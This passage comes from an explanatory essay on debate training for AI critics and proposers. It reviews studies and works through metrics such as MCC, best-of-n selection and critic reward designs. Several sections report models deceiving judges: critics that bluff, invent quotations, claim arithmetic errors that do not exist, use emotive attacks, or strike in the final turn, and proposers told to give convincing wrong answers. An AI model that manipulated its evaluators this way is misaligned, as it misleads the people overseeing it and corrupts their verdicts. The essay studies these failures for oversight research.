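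Some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the critic can't fully explain them within the limit. The limit also doesn't prevent other tactics. Under it, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Almost all of its valid objections were about copying mistakes.

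When the proposer could reply, the weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated less during training, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In its rebuttals, the proposer also resorted to bold type, capital letters and accusations. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found for untrained debaters.

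Kenton and colleagues also told some players to mislead the judge. A proposer told to give convincing wrong answers followed the instruction at first, and once revealed this by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training made it stop following the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of an ordinary proposer. Solving the problem correctly was apparently an easier way to win than hiding an error.

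Training did not correct the critic in the same way. Its misleading instructions were to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. At first it missed blatant errors and conceded to faulty mathematics. Later, with the weakened judge, it claimed arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge believed it. The reward conflicts only with the instruction to defend wrong answers, since a critic gets full reward for talking the judge out of a right answer. The proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic, although the judge's verdicts were worse. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test, because a prompt is easier to override than learned misaligned behaviour.

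Debate also takes more computation because it needs more training steps to reach its peak performance. The two roles may interfere with each other because they share one set of weights, but using separate models would double the memory required. Two methods that take less computation, showing the judge a pair of solutions and making the proposer write numbered steps, did worse than ordinary training without a critic.

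### A better record of winning is not a detection rate

Kenton and colleagues planted no flaws and did not count how many natural ones the critic named. They measured the proposer's accuracy and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. For the latter they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let w be the number of right answers the judge accepts, x the right answers it rejects, y the wrong answers it accepts and z the wrong answers it rejects. Then:

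MCC = (wz − xy) / √((w + x)(y + z)(w + y)(x + z))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In an invented set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a judge that accepts 88 of the right ones and 52 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.39. If the proposer learns to exploit the judge, so that the judge accepts 95 right answers and 90 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.09. The MCC also falls to 0.09 if the critic exploits the judge, so that the judge accepts only 10 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

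The judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The critic may have found more flaws, or the prospect of criticism may have discouraged the proposer from bluffing. Kenton and colleagues also matched critics against proposers from slightly earlier and later in training. Against the same proposer, critics won more often as training went on, until about a quarter of the way through. They could have improved by finding more real flaws or by inventing more persuasive ones.

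Results on this task may also understate what a critic can find. The judge decides whether the final answer is right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. To win, the critic may have to work out the correct answer itself, which is harder than locating one bad step.

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic exploited the judge more openly. It learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the critic first called a solution correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

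The proposer's accuracy still rose, which can happen as long as the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems and judge most of the solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. The two studies therefore differ in more than the critic's behaviour, and neither shows what share of flaws its critics found.

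### Does the critic need training at all?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting among many attempts. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model scored the resulting debates. They could then calculate what would happen if the critic drew m critiques at random and used the most damaging one.

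Suppose the critiques of a solution rank from 1, the least damaging, to N. The critique with rank i is the most damaging of m random draws with probability:

(i/N)ᵐ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵐ

With 10 draws from 50 critiques, one of the five most damaging is chosen 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a single draw. The same method can separately strengthen the proposer by favouring solutions that the judge scores highly.

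On programming problems, strengthening the proposer without a critic made it win more often but reduced its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on the programming problems, Lean proofs or ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

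This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that did not train alongside the proposer worked no better than no critic at all. The reason may be that thousands of training updates teach a proposer to get past a fixed critic, while choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions does not. Gould and colleagues similarly suggest that a stronger critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

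Their experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The main results cover only 28 questions, and heavy selection makes each estimate depend on a handful of critiques. The critics also had no private reasoning. They often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which gave the judge good reason to distrust them. A trained critic that could think first might avoid this.

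### Rewarding the right verdict

A reward based on true answers would give the critic no reason to attack a sound solution. Kenton and colleagues tried two such rewards, training only the critic while the proposer stayed fixed:

- For being right: the critic said whether the solution was correct and earned its reward when that verdict was true.
- For convincing the judge: the critic earned its reward when the judge reached the true verdict after reading its argument.

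The critic learned to give accurate verdicts but made only slow progress at convincing the judge. An accurate verdict does not prove that the critic could name the error. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. If the judge was too resistant, better critics would have limited value, as when the gpt-oss judge in Elasky and colleagues' study wrongly overruled its critic.

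Neither reward can be computed for the problems debate is meant to solve, because nobody knows the answers. A developer could train the critic on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them, but Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the skill carries over.

### Rewarding a better next attempt

Training can also reward a critic for helping the proposer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a proposer answer a mathematics problem, read a critique and answer again. A program checked both answers. This setup gives the critic and proposer the same goal, which removes the constant-sum incentive.

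They first tried three rewards based only on the two answers:

| First answer → second answer | Second answer correct | Improvement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All three rewards made critics better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other. The rewards in the first two columns made critics too conservative, so they protected right answers but did little to correct wrong ones. The last reward made critics aggressive, so they corrected more wrong answers but failed to protect right ones.

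The critic cannot change the first answer, so subtracting that answer's score shifts every possible reward for it equally. The rewards in the first two columns therefore give the critic the same incentive. Suppose an objection is as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and staying silent changes nothing. Under the first two rewards, objecting raises the expected reward when the answer is more likely wrong than right. Under the correction reward, spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, so objecting raises the expected reward whenever the chance of an error exceeds one in six. The correction reward thus encourages the critic to object at a lower chance of error, but does not directly teach it to recognise errors.

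Xi, Huang and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns a reward only for correctly judging the first answer. In the second, it earns 1 if the second answer is correct and another 0.2 if its judgement was correct. The second stage also penalizes the critic for moving too far from the model produced by the first. Both stages need true answers during training, but the finished critic works without them.

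These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the MATH set of competition problems:

| Critic | Critic's verdict correct | Proposer's final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% |
| Trained on example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the second answer | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| First stage only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Second stage only | 79.7% | 47.6% |
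| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The proposer's first answer was wrong 63.1% of the time, so a critic that called every answer wrong would score 63.1% on verdicts. The critic trained on example critiques scored only about 3 points higher.

The first-stage critic judged answers correctly about 9 percentage points more often than CTRL's, but the proposer's final answers were no better. Although the critic had learned to tell whether an answer was wrong, the proposer also needed guidance on how to fix it. Training with only the second stage still worked well, which suggests that rewarding correct verdicts matters more than giving that reward its own stage.

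These critics were small, and their proposers were trained to follow criticism, whereas a proposer in a debate would resist it. But unlike the debate studies, the experiment directly measures whether training made the critic better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

### Rewarding an error that a check confirms

*RLAC* (2025) describes a contest decided by an outside check rather than by persuading a judge. The critic reads the proposer's text or program and names one thing likely to be wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input that the program mishandles. If the check confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

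Let R(c) be 1 if an answer passes check c and 0 if it fails. The answer is fully correct only if it passes every possible check, which means min R(c) = 1. A perfect critic would always pick a failing check if one existed, so the result of that single check would show whether the answer passes all of them. Debate similarly uses one line of argument in place of the whole tree of possible arguments.

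The main experiment used biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference. For eight-sentence biographies by the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share of facts correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65% | – |
| Reward model, with no fact-checking | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 87% | 438,949 |
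| Checking the critic's choices | 24.3 | 3.0 | 89% | 76,800 |

*RLAC* reports that its critic cut the number of checks by a factor of 5.7 with no loss of accuracy, though the biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts than those from exhaustive checking. For four-sentence biographies, the saving was smaller, at a factor of 4.4. On programming, the method scored higher on average than two earlier ones with 9% of their training data. The paper also found that a critic trained alongside the proposer worked better than a fixed one.

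A reliable check reduces k, the probability in the earlier calculation that a false objection succeeds, to nearly zero. The critic then can't gain by bluffing, writing at length or nitpicking about style. It still has no reason to concede, because it must always name a flaw, but a false accusation against a sound answer no longer harms the proposer.

The method's reward limits it in two ways. The critic gets the same reward for reporting a wrong middle name as for reporting an invented career, so it may learn to report whichever errors are easiest to confirm. The reward also depends on having a way to check each reported error, and many of the errors that worry researchers, such as a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, can't be checked with a program or an encyclopaedia. The biography results measure the proposer's accuracy, so they don't show what share of errors the critic could name.

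### When opposition slows learning

Debate theory usually assumes that both debaters know how the judge will respond. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the debaters have to learn this. In each of T rounds, they see a new yes-or-no question, argue, and receive the judge's verdict. They know a set of possible judges that includes the real one, but nobody tells them the true answers. The paper measures how many times the proposer's answer is wrong in the worst case.

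One of their examples shows how an agreeable critic can seem optimal. The same question comes up in each of T rounds, and the proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The judge returns the truth if the argument is good, and whatever answer the critic names if it is bad. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, a critic that always repeats the proposer's answer will leave the wrong answer standing forever. The proposer starts this way a quarter of the time, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4.

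That critic is optimal if critics are judged only by how many debates they might lose in the worst case. When the proposer gives a right answer with the good argument, every critic loses every time, so by that standard a good critic scores the same as a useless one. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the debates that the critic could have won. Under this measure, which they call regret, the critic has to oppose the proposer, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. Training on average reward should also avoid this failure, since a critic that sometimes objected would win more often.

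Another example is less favourable to opposition. It has one special question whose answer is unknown, and endlessly many others whose answer is always no. On the others, the proposer knows the answer but must guess which of two arguments will convince the judge, and nothing it has learned helps. It can therefore expect to lose half of those debates. Losing half the time is also the best worst-case guarantee a proposer can have, so a proposer that keeps guessing at random on the special question still meets it. Two opponents can thus make T/2 mistakes while each does as well as its own objective requires. Cooperating debaters learn the special answer from a single verdict and make at most one mistake.

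The theorem shows that opponents can each have a good worst-case guarantee and still not learn the truth. It doesn't show that learning would be slower under ordinary adversarial training, since a sensible proposer would also remember the verdict on the special question. The cooperating debaters also have the advantage of a shared aim of making few mistakes, which a developer can't easily provide. Nobody sees those mistakes during the process, so a developer can't directly reward the debaters for avoiding them. Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward for honesty for much the same reason.

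Lechner and colleagues also prove that a judge's errors can multiply a learner's mistakes, even with cooperation. If a problem takes up to D mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × D. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels directly, the number of mistakes grows roughly with k alone. Because a few wrong verdicts can cause so many mistakes, developers have another reason to stop critics from producing them.

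### Objecting more and finding more

Training can change how readily a critic objects, how well it recognises errors, or both. Suppose, in an invented example, that a critic gives each answer a suspicion score and objects when the score is above a threshold. The scores for sound and flawed answers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for flawed answers is centred 1 unit higher. Lowering the threshold makes the critic object more often to both kinds of answer, while widening the gap between the curves to 2 units makes it better at recognising flaws.

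The last two columns give the proposer's advantage from honesty, dj − fk, in percentage points. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every objection to a flawed answer identifies the right flaw.

| Critic | Objects to flawed answers (d) | Objects to sound answers (f) | Discerning judge (j = 0.8, k = 0.4) | Judge that believes all objections equally (j = k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 16% | 34 | 27 |
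| Objects more | 84% | 50% | 47 | 27 |
| Objects almost always | 98% | 84% | 45 | 11 |
| Recognises more flaws | 84% | 16% | 61 | 55 |

Training a critic to object more helps when the judge can dismiss false objections. When the judge can't, the extra objections bring no benefit at first and then do harm. Training a critic to recognise more flaws helps with both kinds of judge.

Counting only concessions, or only objections to flawed answers, would not distinguish the second critic from the fourth, because both object to 84% of flawed answers. The decline in concessions that Kenton and colleagues observed could therefore reflect a lower threshold for objecting, better recognition of flaws, or both. *Critique-RL* provides better evidence of improved recognition, because its critics' verdicts became more accurate across right and wrong answers combined, but those critics were not trained to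 defeat an opponent.

Researchers could test whether debate training makes a critic more adversarial by saving copies of the critic at several points in training and giving each copy the same solutions, half with seeded flaws and half sound. They would keep the proposer, prompt and word limit fixed, and count how often each copy named the seeded flaw and how often it attacked a sound solution.
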